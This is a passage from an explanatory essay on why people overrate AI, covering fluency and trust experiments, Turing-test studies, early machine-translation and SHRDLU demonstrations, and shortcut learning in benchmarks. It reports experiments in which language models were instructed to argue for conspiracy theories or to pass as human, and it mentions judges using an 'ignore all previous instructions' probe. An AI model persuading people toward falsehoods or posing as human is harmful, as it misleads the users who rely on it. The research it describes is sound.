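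Weizenbaum never carried out his experiments. A group at Massachusetts General Hospital used ELIZA for research on two-party conversation, and the sociologist Harold Garfinkel studied how its users made sense of the replies but did not publish the work. Meanwhile, the programmer Bernie Cosell wrote his own version from the 1966 paper, and it spread over the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet. In 1977 the magazine *Creative Computing* printed another in BASIC, a language that came with most home computers. Pruijt found that the publicly available BASIC versions did not come close to Weizenbaum's specification. Most people who have tried ELIZA since then have therefore used an imitation, often a cruder one. The original code was missing until researchers found it in 2021.

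## Experiments on how people judge a fluent machine

Weizenbaum's stories about ELIZA's users lack a comparison, so nobody knows how his secretary would have treated a clumsier program or one that got its facts wrong. An experiment provides that comparison by giving different versions of a chatbot to similar groups of people and asking every group the same questions.

To find out whether fluency hides errors, researchers have to vary fluency and accuracy separately. A 2026 study at Radboud University did this with chats about *The Lord of the Rings*. Some chats were highly fluent and others were not, and each kind came with and without false statements. The readers had all passed a quiz on the subject. This matters because someone who doesn't know the story will miss an error however the chatbot words it. The four versions let researchers compare how much a false statement lowers readers'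 opinion of a fluent chatbot and of a clumsy one.

Bernhard, Brendel and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Can you imagine?*, report a difference of this kind in customer service. In their online experiment, hallucinations (statements that a model makes up) reduced people's satisfaction with a chatbot less when the chatbot seemed human. This doesn't show that people believed the hallucinations, since they may have noticed the errors and forgiven them more readily when the chatbot seemed human.

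### Trust in what a chatbot states

Liao and Sundar tested belief more directly in *Chat but Verify*. They told 477 people that they were helping to try out a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent the assistant a prompt from a prepared list and got a false answer in either a highly conversational style or a much less conversational one. One of the falsehoods was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer, as McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. People who got the conversational version found the information more credible, even when it was this absurd.

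Liao and Sundar explain the result with what they call the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are mechanical and can neither make subjective judgements nor detect emotions. A conversational manner weakened this assumption, and trust rose. If they are right, the participants made an odd inference, since a machine's ability to detect emotions has no bearing on whether ginger treats cancer. The explanation is less certain than the effect because the experiment could assign people a manner of delivery but not an assumption about machines.

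The same experiment tested a remedy. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button that checked the answer before they could continue, some could choose whether to click it, and some had neither the icon nor the button. Trust fell only among participants who clicked, not among those who saw only the icon. Nearly half of those given the choice clicked. People who choose to check may already be more suspicious, so the group that had to click provides a fairer test.

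Every answer in this experiment was false, so we cannot tell from it whether a conversational manner makes people more gullible or just more trusting of all answers, true or false. In four experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers instructed equally capable models to argue either for the theory or against it. The models moved average belief substantially in both directions, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. People whose model argued for the conspiracy rated it as more informative and reported more trust in AI than people whose model argued against it.

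Costello and colleagues also found that large changes of mind were more common among people who heard the case against a conspiracy theory, and that later corrections reversed the effect of hearing the case for it. Instructing the models to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to try. Listeners had little defence of their own against a well-argued falsehood, so the outcome depended a good deal on what the model would write.

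Another way to study trust is to ask people how likely an answer is to be right, then count how many such answers are right. Mark Steyvers and colleagues did this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). They used expected calibration error, which groups answers by how confident someone is in them and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy. If people feel 90 per cent sure of a group of answers and 60 per cent are correct, the gap for that group is 30 percentage points.

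Participants in this study read the models' answers with the models' usual explanations, and their ratings had a much larger calibration error than the models' own confidence. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because participants were overconfident, often giving high ratings to answers that were much less reliable than they thought. The models were overconfident on these questions too, but their confidence was still a better guide to accuracy than the participants' ratings. The models' confidence therefore contained information about the reliability of their answers that their explanations did not convey to readers.

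The wording of an answer may be partly responsible. *How the chatbot earns your Trust* (Witten, 2025) summarises a master's thesis at Aalborg University in which 24 people put yes/no questions to a chatbot that opened its answers with phrases such as "I'm sure that" or "I think maybe". They rated the confident answers as more credible, although some lost trust when the chatbot was too assertive and could not back up what it stated. With so few participants, this is only weak evidence.

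People do not simply believe whatever is well written. In the experiments reported in *A moral Turing test*, participants read justifications for moral and other choices, some written by people and some by language models. They could tell the two apart more often than chance, but less than 75 per cent of the time. They were less inclined to agree with a justification if they believed that an AI had written it, whether or not one had. A reader with this prejudice may reject a machine's good argument, or accept its bad one after mistaking the author for a person.

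### From one answer to the next

A user can judge correctly whether a chatbot's answer about ginger is true and still misjudge what else the chatbot can do. For example, a user who checks a chatbot's translation of a letter and finds it accurate is right to trust that translation, but she may then assume that the chatbot can also tell her whether the letter is legally binding. The experiments described so far mostly concern trust in a chatbot's statements, though a general question about "trust in AI", such as the one Costello and colleagues asked, also covers trust in its abilities.

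*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), by Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan, is about how people revise their expectations of a model on other questions after seeing it get one right or wrong. Vafa and his colleagues call the rule behind these revisions the human generalization function. They collected examples of such inferences and found that people make them in predictable ways and do not just guess.

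This regularity creates a problem if a model can have one ability without the others that usually accompany it in people. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse than a less capable one on the tasks people choose to use it for.

A company can lose money by switching to a better model if its staff misjudge which requests the model can handle, as some invented figures show. Suppose a right answer earns the company one unit and a wrong answer costs it ten. The old model is visibly limited, so the staff give it only 100 simple requests. It gets 98 right, for a net gain of 78 units. A new model would get 99 of these right, and it handles some difficult requests so impressively that the staff give it another 200 that look no harder to them. It gets 165 of those right. Across all 300 requests, the company earns 264 units and loses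 360 from 36 wrong answers, for a net loss of 96, even though the new model may be better at every kind of request.

Vafa and colleagues measure this second step of the inference from good language to understanding. They studied people in the aggregate, so individuals may generalise differently. They also expect the way people generalise to change as people learn more about these systems. A user who has seen a chatbot write an excellent essay and then miscount its words may now be more cautious.

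### Turing's game

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed what became the most famous experiment on how people judge machines, though he meant it as a test of the machines. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes his original game, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a woman and with a man who pretends to be her, and has to decide which is the woman. Turing proposed replacing the man with a machine and asking whether the judge would be wrong as often. In the usual modern version, the judge talks to a person and a machine and has to pick the person.

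Wellyanto and colleagues point out that Turing predicted that, by around 2000, judges would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying a machine after five minutes, but that he did not make this his criterion for passing. People often cite it as the standard instead.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Jones and Bergen ran the modern version of the test with 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The judge saw two chats side by side, one with another participant and one with a machine, and had up to five minutes before deciding which was the human. The 1,023 games had a median length of eight messages.

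The researchers told every language model to convince the judge that it was human, and gave it some useful facts, such as recent news. In some games they also told the model to write as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They included ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, as a baseline. If judges had been unable to identify even ELIZA as a machine, a score of 50 per cent for a newer model would have meant only that the judges were guessing or not paying attention.

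Jones and Bergen later repeated the experiment with a fixed length of 15 minutes and 205 people from Prolific. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they used GPT-5. The table gives the percentage of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

| System | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69 | 76 | |
| GPT-5, persona | | | 59 |
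| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28 | 42 | |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26 | 47 | |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17 | 25 | |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 17 |

When GPT-4.5 used the persona, judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the real people competing against it, but they usually identified it correctly when it had no persona. Given three times as long, judges still chose GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of games and did no better than chance at detecting LLaMa-3.1. Newer models have since replaced all of these models.

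ELIZA won 20 of its 73 games (27 per cent) against the Prolific judges, two short of the number needed to meet Turing's prediction for the year 2000. Jones and Bergen found from the judges' explanations that many had chosen ELIZA as the human because it did not behave like an AI. One judge doubted that an AI would be so rude. In these games, people took ELIZA for a person because it was worse at conversation than they expected a modern machine to be, not because they credited it with understanding, as its early users supposedly had.

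### What the judges went by

Turing imagined judges asking about poetry, chess and arithmetic. Jones and Bergen's judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in 50 per cent, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style, such as a typing error, or how smoothly the conversation had gone.

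Some of the most popular approaches were among the least useful. Questions about human experiences rarely exposed a model, probably because the training text is full of people describing experiences like falling in love or feeling the wind on their faces. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few tried this, though, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Judges also tended to be right when they reasoned that a witness must be human because it did not know something.

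Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, found that judges in Finland made similar mistakes. They expected Finnish to be harder for a model than English, since there is less Finnish text to learn from and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written standard. In May 2026 they had 36 people question another participant and ChatGPT 5.2. Of these judges, 17 correctly identified the person, 16 mistook the machine for the person, and 3 were undecided.

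In earlier studies with human impostors, who tend to slip up in a group's way of talking, language was the most reliable clue. When the impostor was a language model, judges cited colloquial Finnish as the sign of a human in 23 exchanges, but only 2 of those verdicts were correct and 15 were wrong. In one exchange, the judge asked what tips each respondent would give their ten-year-old self. The judge took the reply with a missing comma and a spoken verb form to be the human's, but the machine had written it. A person had written the other reply, which recommended buying Bitcoin at 18.

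Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the result depends partly on what judges know about AI, but Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted who judged well. These findings are compatible if people who think they know the technology well still have an outdated picture of it.

The Finnish result is weaker evidence than it seems that people could not tell the model from a human. Segersven and Henttonen counted the model as having passed because the judges' verdicts did not differ significantly from chance, but with only 36 judges, the test could reliably detect only a large difference. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect score, the judges averaged 0.03. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36, and a score at the upper end would mean that judges were right about two times in three. The software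 also gave the model the length of the human's answer to match, which removed a clue the judges might have used.

Wellyanto and colleagues tried a harder version of the game, in which a model used ten years of one researcher's personal messages to imitate him or her to friends and colleagues. Judges picked the real researcher in 13 of 20 rounds, which is also too few to distinguish from chance. Passing as human seems harder still in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified spoken dialogues correctly 73 per cent of the time. Nine AI models given the same task averaged 45 per cent, so the ability to play the game does not guarantee the ability to judge it.

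### Whether passing is evidence of ability

Turing defended the test by arguing that if we cannot tell a machine from a person, we have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. Jones and Bergen add that a judge can ask anything and follow up wherever an answer seems weak, whereas a benchmark's questions are fixed and may have appeared in a model's training data. Comparison with a real person also raises the standard, because a machine that wins half its games has to seem more human than the person in half of them, which takes more than avoiding obvious mistakes.

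Segersven and Henttonen think that people who dismiss passing as surface mimicry underestimate how much a speaker must know to do it. In the earlier Finnish research, even the children of Somali immigrants, who had grown up in Finland, found it hard to pass as members of the Finnish majority. In a test among rock climbers, a language model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

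The main objection to the Turing test is that judges may ask anything, so it is demanding only if they ask demanding questions. In most of Jones and Bergen's games they did not. The scores are also a poor ranking of ability. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it could summarise an article or write a working computer program and ELIZA could do neither. Its low score reflects how often judges recognised it as a machine.

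A machine can lose by displaying ability. If judges take ignorance as a sign of humanity, a model that knows the capital of every country has to pretend that it doesn't. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Bergen as seeing the test more and more as a measure of humanlikeness rather than intelligence. Even this is generous, because GPT-4.5 beat the people it played against, and no machine can be more human than a human being. GPT-4.5 fit the judges' ideas of how people write, as opposed to machines, better than those people did.

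The persona is the most disputed part of the evidence. It roughly doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing anything the model had learned, which suggests that a poor performance without it was weak evidence of the model's competence. Jones and Bergen reply to critics that every program needs instructions, including ELIZA, but they concede that the models could not easily work out for themselves how to seem human. In the Finnish study, Segersven and Henttonen asked the model to write the role prompt. Its prompt included instructions to be brief, to hesitate, to forget details and to avoid seeming too balanced. This suggests that a newer model can describe, at least when asked directly, what Jones and Bergen had to spell out for an older one.

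A pass therefore supports a fairly specific claim about ability. GPT-5, unlike ELIZA, could keep up a casual written conversation in English for 15 minutes, in character, well enough that strangers looking for a machine more often than not picked it over a real person as the human.

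## How researchers read too much into demonstrations and names

Researchers have overrated programs too, even though they know how their own programs work and have months with them, rather than the few minutes a Turing test judge gets with a stranger's program. Some generalised from success in a small domain that they had arranged themselves, and some treated the name of a program or a test as a description of what it did.

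### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences on to cards, and a computer printed them in English. One read "We transmit thoughts by means of speech". The *New York Times* and other major newspapers reported the demonstration on their front pages the next day.

Hutchins reports in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that the system had a dictionary of 250 word stems and endings and used six rules. Leon Dostert, who directed Georgetown University's language institute, and the linguist Paul Garvin had chosen about sixty sentences, most of them on organic chemistry. The dictionary contained only the vocabulary these sentences needed.

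Each dictionary entry had code numbers, and the program followed rules for checking the codes on neighbouring items. For example, the Russian stem *ugl-* can belong to the word for "coal" or the word for "angle". When the program reached this stem, it checked the ending that followed. The ending *-a* had the code 222, which selected the second translation, "angle". The rule is based on Russian grammar, in which the two words take different endings in the form that the sentences used.

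Other codes had less to do with Russian. The program translated the verb *yavlyayetsya* as "appears" or "constitutes", depending on a code attached to the word before it. "Vladimir" carried the code for "appears", producing "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning". "Law" carried the code for "constitutes", producing "Penal law constitutes an important section of legislation". But the name Vladimir doesn't determine the verb's meaning. With the same codes, a Russian sentence meaning that Vladimir constitutes a problem would have come out with "appears". In a sentence about the science of oxygen compounds, the program used the code on "compounds", although the subject of the verb was "science". Hutchins calls this "a bit of trickery".

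Dostert and Garvin also chose sentences that avoided difficulties. None was a question or contained a negative or subordinate clause, and no word had more than two possible translations.

Members of the Georgetown group later denied that the demonstration was a deception, and the program did translate by following its rules. Hutchins accepts this defence mainly for the chemistry sentences. With a larger dictionary, the system could have translated many more sentences of the form "They produce starch out of potatoes". But Garvin had designed codes especially for the demonstration to handle the general sentences, such as the one about Vladimir. Newspapers preferred to quote these sentences, so readers judged the system's breadth by the examples that relied least on a general method.

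Dostert forecast that machine translation in important areas of several languages might be an accomplished fact in "five, perhaps three" years. He also estimated that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, or about 17 times as many rules as in the demonstration for 80 times the vocabulary. The demonstration provided no evidence for this ratio, since he had tried only one size of vocabulary. He did warn that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one, and he called the system a "Kitty Hawk", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights. Even that comparison implied great progress to come, because readers in 1954 knew that the Wright brothers' aeroplane had led to airliners.

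The demonstration attracted funding from the Central Intelligence Agency, about $400,000 over three years and later almost $1.5 million. The enlarged Georgetown group examined the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it. Groups elsewhere in the United States and in Europe began their own research, but the results over the next ten years disappointed the agencies funding it. Those agencies appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which reported in 1966 that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

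ALPAC also misread the 1954 demonstration. The system had translated only sentences chosen to suit it, but the committee, like the enthusiasts, treated the results as a measure of how well a machine could translate in general. It compared those translations, which needed no correction, with one from a later Georgetown system, which needed a good deal, and concluded that the early results had been deceptively encouraging. This comparison made the later work look like a decline.

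### SHRDLU and its toy blocks

Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, written at MIT between 1968 and 1970, was a much more capable program. It controlled a simulated robot arm above a table of coloured blocks, pyramids and boxes, and a user typed instructions and questions in English. In the conversation reproduced in *SHRDLU the Robot*, the user tells it to grasp "the pyramid" when there are several on the table, and it replies that it doesn't know which one he means. It can find a block taller than the one it is holding and put it into the box. When asked afterwards, it can explain why it moved a particular block.

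Winograd, in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program for Understanding Natural Language* (1971), describes a program that combines a complete grammatical analysis of each sentence with information about the conversation and the world. For example, the command "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" has two grammatical readings. The user may want the pyramid that is already on the block put into the box, or may want the pyramid put on a block that is in the box. The program can look for a blue pyramid standing on a block and discard the first reading if there is none.

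This check is enough because the table exists only in the computer, and SHRDLU's record of it is complete. By contrast, someone told to "put the letter on the desk in the hall" may have to guess the meaning from what people usually do with letters. SHRDLU's vocabulary is also easier. In its world, "pick up" can only mean lifting an object, but in everyday English it can also mean collecting a child from school, catching a cold or learning some of a language.

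According to *Winograd's SHRDLU*, Winograd worked in a small domain because he believed that grammar, meaning and inference have to be studied together, and that researchers could best try out elaborate models of language by building a working program for a single domain. This was a sensible research strategy, but it left open whether the program would work in a larger domain.

In 1977 Terry Winograd, who created SHRDLU, compared AI to medieval alchemy, in which people poured substances together without a satisfactory theory, though he added that the alchemists' experience had provided data for chemistry. In a 1991 interview for the Charles Babbage Institute, he recalled working through SHRDLU's famous conversation line by line. He said the program would probably have answered other questions if they were close to the ones in that conversation, but nobody had tried to make it good enough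 to hand to another person because the pressure was to produce something one could demonstrate. He thought this pressure had harmed AI by encouraging programs that looked good in a demonstration but lacked the structure to work more generally.

### Whether a first success is a first step

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom MIT hired in 1951 to survey the prospects for machine translation, coined the term "first-step fallacy" for the underlying mistake. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who described it as the claim that research has been "inching along a continuum" that ends in AI, so any improvement counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

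Yngve (1964) recalls that in machine translation, replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent produced useless results. Researchers then added simple rules for choosing between meanings and rearranging words, which improved the translations considerably but left them far from satisfactory.

Bar-Hillel thought computers could not produce high-quality translations on their own because they lacked everyday knowledge. His example in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) is a boy who finds his toy box in "the pen". Readers take this to be a playpen because they know that a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Translators use countless facts of this kind, and Bar-Hillel saw no conceivable way to give them all to a computer. Masterman (1959), replying to an earlier version, objected that English speakers do not understand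 the sentence either. If so, Bar-Hillel had picked a poor example, but translators would still need to know about the world.

Dreyfus saw a related obstacle. In the preface to Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the computer scientist Anthony Oettinger explains that people pick out what is relevant in a situation, but programs have enormous difficulty doing so unless someone has artificially constrained their environment. SHRDLU's table was artificially constrained in this way.

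These arguments contain two claims that need different evidence. The first is that success in a restricted domain doesn't show that a method will work outside it, and the Georgetown system is enough to establish this. The second is that computers face an obstacle they cannot overcome. Slow progress can't establish that, just as quick progress couldn't establish Dostert's forecast. Oettinger noted that slow progress might be normal when solving a hard problem. The mathematician Seymour Papert, in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as evidence that none existed. The monkey comparison is persuasive because we know that trees stop well short of the moon, but nobody knew in advance where a given AI method would stop.

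To find out what a system can do, one has to go beyond the demonstration, for example by letting somebody else choose the material. At a conference in Teddington in 1961, a group led by Ariadne Lukjanow, who had recently left Georgetown, showed excellent translations from the newspaper *Pravda*. The group refused every request to try another Russian text, and Hutchins regards this as a clear case of deception.

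It also helps to count how many new procedures each added sentence needs. At Georgetown, A. F. R. Brown worked alone on French, writing procedures for one sentence, testing them on another and adding whatever was missing. If the thousandth sentence needs as many new procedures as the tenth, the method is only accumulating sentences. If the number falls towards zero, the method works on new sentences, at least those from similar texts. Some designs give a reason to expect the number to fall. A Soviet system of 1956 was also small, with 952 English words, but its dictionary, unlike the Georgetown codes, recorded whether a word was a noun, a verb or an adjective. A rule about nouns could therefore apply to nouns added later, and Hutchins judges that the system could readily expand into other subjects.

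By these standards, training large networks on text has extended much further than any method Bar-Hillel or Dreyfus criticised. In 2021 Mitchell, who is sceptical of AI forecasts, listed translation between hundreds of languages among the things that had proved relatively easy for machines. Current models also summarise documents, answer questions about them and write programs, without anyone writing rules for each task. They can use knowledge acquired in training to tell a playpen from a writing pen, which Bar-Hillel wrongly thought no computer could do.

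This success doesn't show that the forecasts of 1954 were right, because today's models did not grow out of the Georgetown codes or SHRDLU. Dreyfus and Dreyfus distinguished a school of AI that used logic from one that used statistics and took an idealised brain as its model, and language models are much closer to the second. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), Dreyfus judged that attempts to produce general intelligence with rules and facts had failed, but he conceded that this failure did not prove such AI impossible.

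GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator of 2020, is a harder case for the argument. Mitchell cites its description as a "step toward general intelligence" as an example of the fallacy. But the description was fair, because OpenAI built GPT-3's successors by enlarging and adding to the same method, and they can do much that GPT-3 could not. People who described GPT-3 this way also had better evidence than Dostert had. OpenAI researchers had trained networks of many sizes and found that errors in predicting text fell steadily as the networks grew. This was a reason to expect a larger model to predict text better, though it did not show which tasks the model would master.

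### Wishful mnemonics

A programmer can also mislead people with the name he gives a piece of code. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976), Drew McDermott attacked "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes the code will do. He wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question" until proven innocent, and may mislead himself most of all. McDermott's advice was to call the loop G0034 instead and see whether the researcher can still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

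Dostert's description of the Georgetown experiment does badly on this test. He wrote about "meaning determination", but if we call the routine G0034, it checks a number on the previous word and prints "appears" or "constitutes", which doesn't seem to determine any meaning. Winograd's SHRDLU does better. He called one component a "heuristic understander", and if we rename it G0034, the program still works out which pyramid the user means, or asks. People who say that SHRDLU understood commands about blocks can cite this behaviour, but it doesn't justify the broader suggestion in the name.

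Paine (2009), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, describes another kind of researcher McDermott criticized, one who identifies the faults in version I of a program and then acts as though he had written version II. This discourages others from writing version II. It is also a small example of the first-step fallacy, because the researcher takes the second step for granted. McDermott admitted making such mistakes himself.

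A neutral name removes a bad reason for crediting a program with understanding, but it isn't evidence that the program lacks understanding. A person whose brain regions were all labelled with numbers would still understand English. Renaming is also harder to apply to a language model, because training produced most of its inner workings and no programmer named them. The wishful words are more likely to appear in descriptions of the whole system. Mitchell's examples include IBM's statement that its Watson program "understands context and nuance in seven languages". She grants that engineers may use such words as shorthand, but thinks they mislead the public and can unconsciously influence experts.

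### Benchmarks named after abilities

Mitchell applies McDermott's criticism to tests. Researchers name benchmarks after the skills they hope to measure. The full name of GLUE refers to language understanding, that of a dataset called RACE to reading comprehension, and that of a dataset from Stanford to question answering. By 2021 the best systems had outscored people on all three, and CNN Business had announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. The people tested were typically paid online workers. Mitchell objects that the benchmarks test only very limited versions of the named abilities, and that many of them contain statistical patterns that systems can exploit.

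Researchers can also read too much into benchmarks. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no fixed set of data can measure a general ability. They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that claims to show everything in the whole wide world, a claim that adding rooms would not make true. The museum has a room for carrots and another for things you find on a wall, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

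GLUE's tasks resemble those rooms. Its makers informally asked colleagues for suggestions, received about 30, and narrowed them down largely for practical reasons, such as licences, awkward formats and whether systems still had room to improve. Raji and colleagues count eight tasks, all in English: two concern single sentences, two concern similarity or paraphrase, and four concern what follows from a text. The tasks don't systematically cover the skills that understanding requires, and they particularly neglect what speakers mean beyond their literal words.

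The museum comparison is weaker evidence than this history. A finite test can be good evidence about a domain if its questions are a fair sample of it. GLUE's makers did not define a domain and sample from it, so nobody can say how far a score applies beyond the chosen tasks. Raji and colleagues accept that the benchmark can show whether a system generalises across those tasks. They also credit it with the first effective demonstration of BERT, a Google language model that they call a breakthrough. Progress on GLUE was therefore real, even though the tasks could not establish as much as the name implied.

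An average score over several tasks also hides differences in how much accuracy each task needs. Raji and colleagues cite the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80 per cent accuracy may be enough for classifying irises, while someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom might want 99 per cent. A buyer may need the system only for the task it does worst.

Shared benchmarks began in the 1980s partly to prevent overselling. They used narrow tasks, such as speech recognition, and a common scoring method. Raji and colleagues think that benchmarks presented as general now encourage the overselling they were supposed to prevent. In January 2021, Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". Microsoft relied on the benchmark's name and treated a first success as a step toward general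 AI. Under McDermott's remedy, the company would have said that DeBERTa had a higher average score than a group of people on eight sets of English-language exercises, half of which were question answering.

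## How a test can be passed by a shortcut

DeBERTa's SuperGLUE score was a correct count of right answers, but it supports a claim about understanding language only if a system has to understand the questions to answer them. Often a system doesn't have to, because the test contains a shortcut, a pattern in the items that lets it find the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. A pupil who notices that the longest option in her teacher's multiple-choice tests is usually correct can pass without reading the chapter. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers found many such patterns in well-known language tests, usually by removing or altering the part of a question that ought to matter and checking whether the systems' answers changed.

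### Answering with half the question missing

In natural language inference, a system receives two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Several GLUE tasks take this form, and researchers had high expectations for them. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) quotes one researcher's view that solving the task perfectly "entails human level understanding of language".

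Training a neural network on the task takes many examples. For the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), researchers showed photo captions to paid online workers and asked for three new sentences about each: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The true sentence is "There are at least three people on a loading dock", the possible one is that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family, and the false one is that she is not taking money for them.

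Each of these items is reasonable, but the workers kept reusing the same tricks. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that the workers often produced a true sentence by making the caption vaguer, with words such as "animal" or "outdoors", and a possible one by inventing a purpose or adding an adjective. For a false sentence they used "nobody", or "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity. They also used "cat", probably because so many photos showed dogs. The instructions may be partly responsible, since their sample answer for two dogs running through a field was "There are animals outdoors".

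Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the second sentences alone. The correct label depends on whether the second sentence follows from or contradicts the first, a caption, so the second sentence should not be enough to determine it. The classifier nevertheless chose the right label for 67.0 per cent of the SNLI test items, compared with 34.3 per cent for always choosing the most common label. Poliak and colleagues independently got 69.0 per cent with a neural network. They tried ten datasets and beat the most common label on six. On one of the six, their network scored 86.6 per cent using only the second sentence, while the best published system, which used both, had scored 80.6.

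The best systems of the time scored about 89 per cent on SNLI. That is about 55 points above a baseline of 34 per cent, but only about 20 points above a baseline of 69.

To find out how much the best systems relied on the telltale words, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test into items their classifier had got right and items it had got wrong. The strongest of three systems scored 93.4 per cent on the first group and 72.7 on the second. They concluded that such systems relied heavily on the cues and that people had overestimated progress. The gap supports their conclusion, but 72.7 per cent is still surprisingly high, because a system that used the same cues in the same way as the classifier would have got every item in the second group wrong. These systems must have used something else, possibly the first sentence or a subtler pattern in the second.

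### Whether the models used the cue

If a classifier succeeds with only half the question, the dataset contains a shortcut, but a model given the whole question does not necessarily use it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, ask the reader to imagine a person learning the task from these examples. She has to learn the telltale words if we hide the first sentences from her, but she may learn to do the task properly if we let her read everything.

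They tested this on RoBERTa, an improved version of Google's BERT, after training it on SNLI. They took 300 items that a simple model could answer from surface cues, rewrote the first sentence of each so that the answer changed, and left the second unchanged. In one item, the second sentence describes a little girl riding her ox in a desert. The original first sentence contradicted this by describing her walking the ox through a lush green field. In the rewritten first sentence, the ox carries her through the Sahara. A system that looked only at the second sentence would give its old answer and be wrong.

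RoBERTa was right on 76 to 90 per cent of the rewritten items for five of the six kinds of change, and on 42 per cent when the answer changed from "neither" to "follows". A model that treated the text as a collection of words and short phrases got 16 per cent overall. RoBERTa had therefore learned to use the first sentence in most cases, even though many items in the dataset could be answered without it. But *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the experiment to more tasks and datasets and found that some models do rely on only part of the input, depending on the task and the data.

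A dataset can contain shortcuts even when no model can answer its questions from half the input. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows this by planting a code word in each of the two sentences in each example, so that the label can be worked out from both code words together but not from either one alone. A model that receives one sentence can only guess, while a model that receives both can get a perfect score without comparing their meanings.

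Removing a shortcut can also show that the models of the time have no other way to answer. The dataset in *Adversarial NLI* (2019) was much harder to answer from the second sentence alone. In the last two of its three rounds, a RoBERTa model trained on the dataset scored about 43 per cent with both sentences and about 42 per cent with only the second.

### A sentence in which every word matches

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) guessed which faulty rules a network might learn, then wrote items on which those rules give the wrong answer. They called the test HANS, for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems.

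One such rule is to answer "follows" whenever every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. It is a tempting rule to learn. In MultiNLI, a training set with more varied texts than SNLI, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that supported it and 261 that went against it. The rule gives the right answer for this pair:

The judge was paid by the actor. → The actor paid the judge.

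It gives the wrong answer for this one:

The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor.

"The", "doctor", "paid" and "actor" all occur in the first sentence, so under the rule the second sentence follows from it. But "was paid by" means that the actor paid the doctor, whereas in the second sentence the doctor paid the actor. A reader who ignores "was" and "by" misses the information needed to tell whether the second sentence follows.

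McCoy and colleagues tested four systems trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, which scored 84 per cent on ordinary MultiNLI items. On HANS, the systems were nearly always right when the faulty rules gave the right answer. When the rules gave the wrong answer, the systems' accuracy was mostly below 10 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. BERT scored 0 per cent on the simplest reversals, in which the judge calls the lawyer and the question is whether the lawyer called the judge. A system merely confused by grammar would have got some of these right by luck, so a score of zero suggests a consistent wrong rule. This makes HANS better evidence about the models themselves than the success of a classifier given only half the question.

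Linguists who had never seen HANS scored 97 per cent, so the items can be solved. Online workers scored only 76 per cent, but they probably were not using the rules, because they made about as many mistakes on items where the rules work as on items where they don't.

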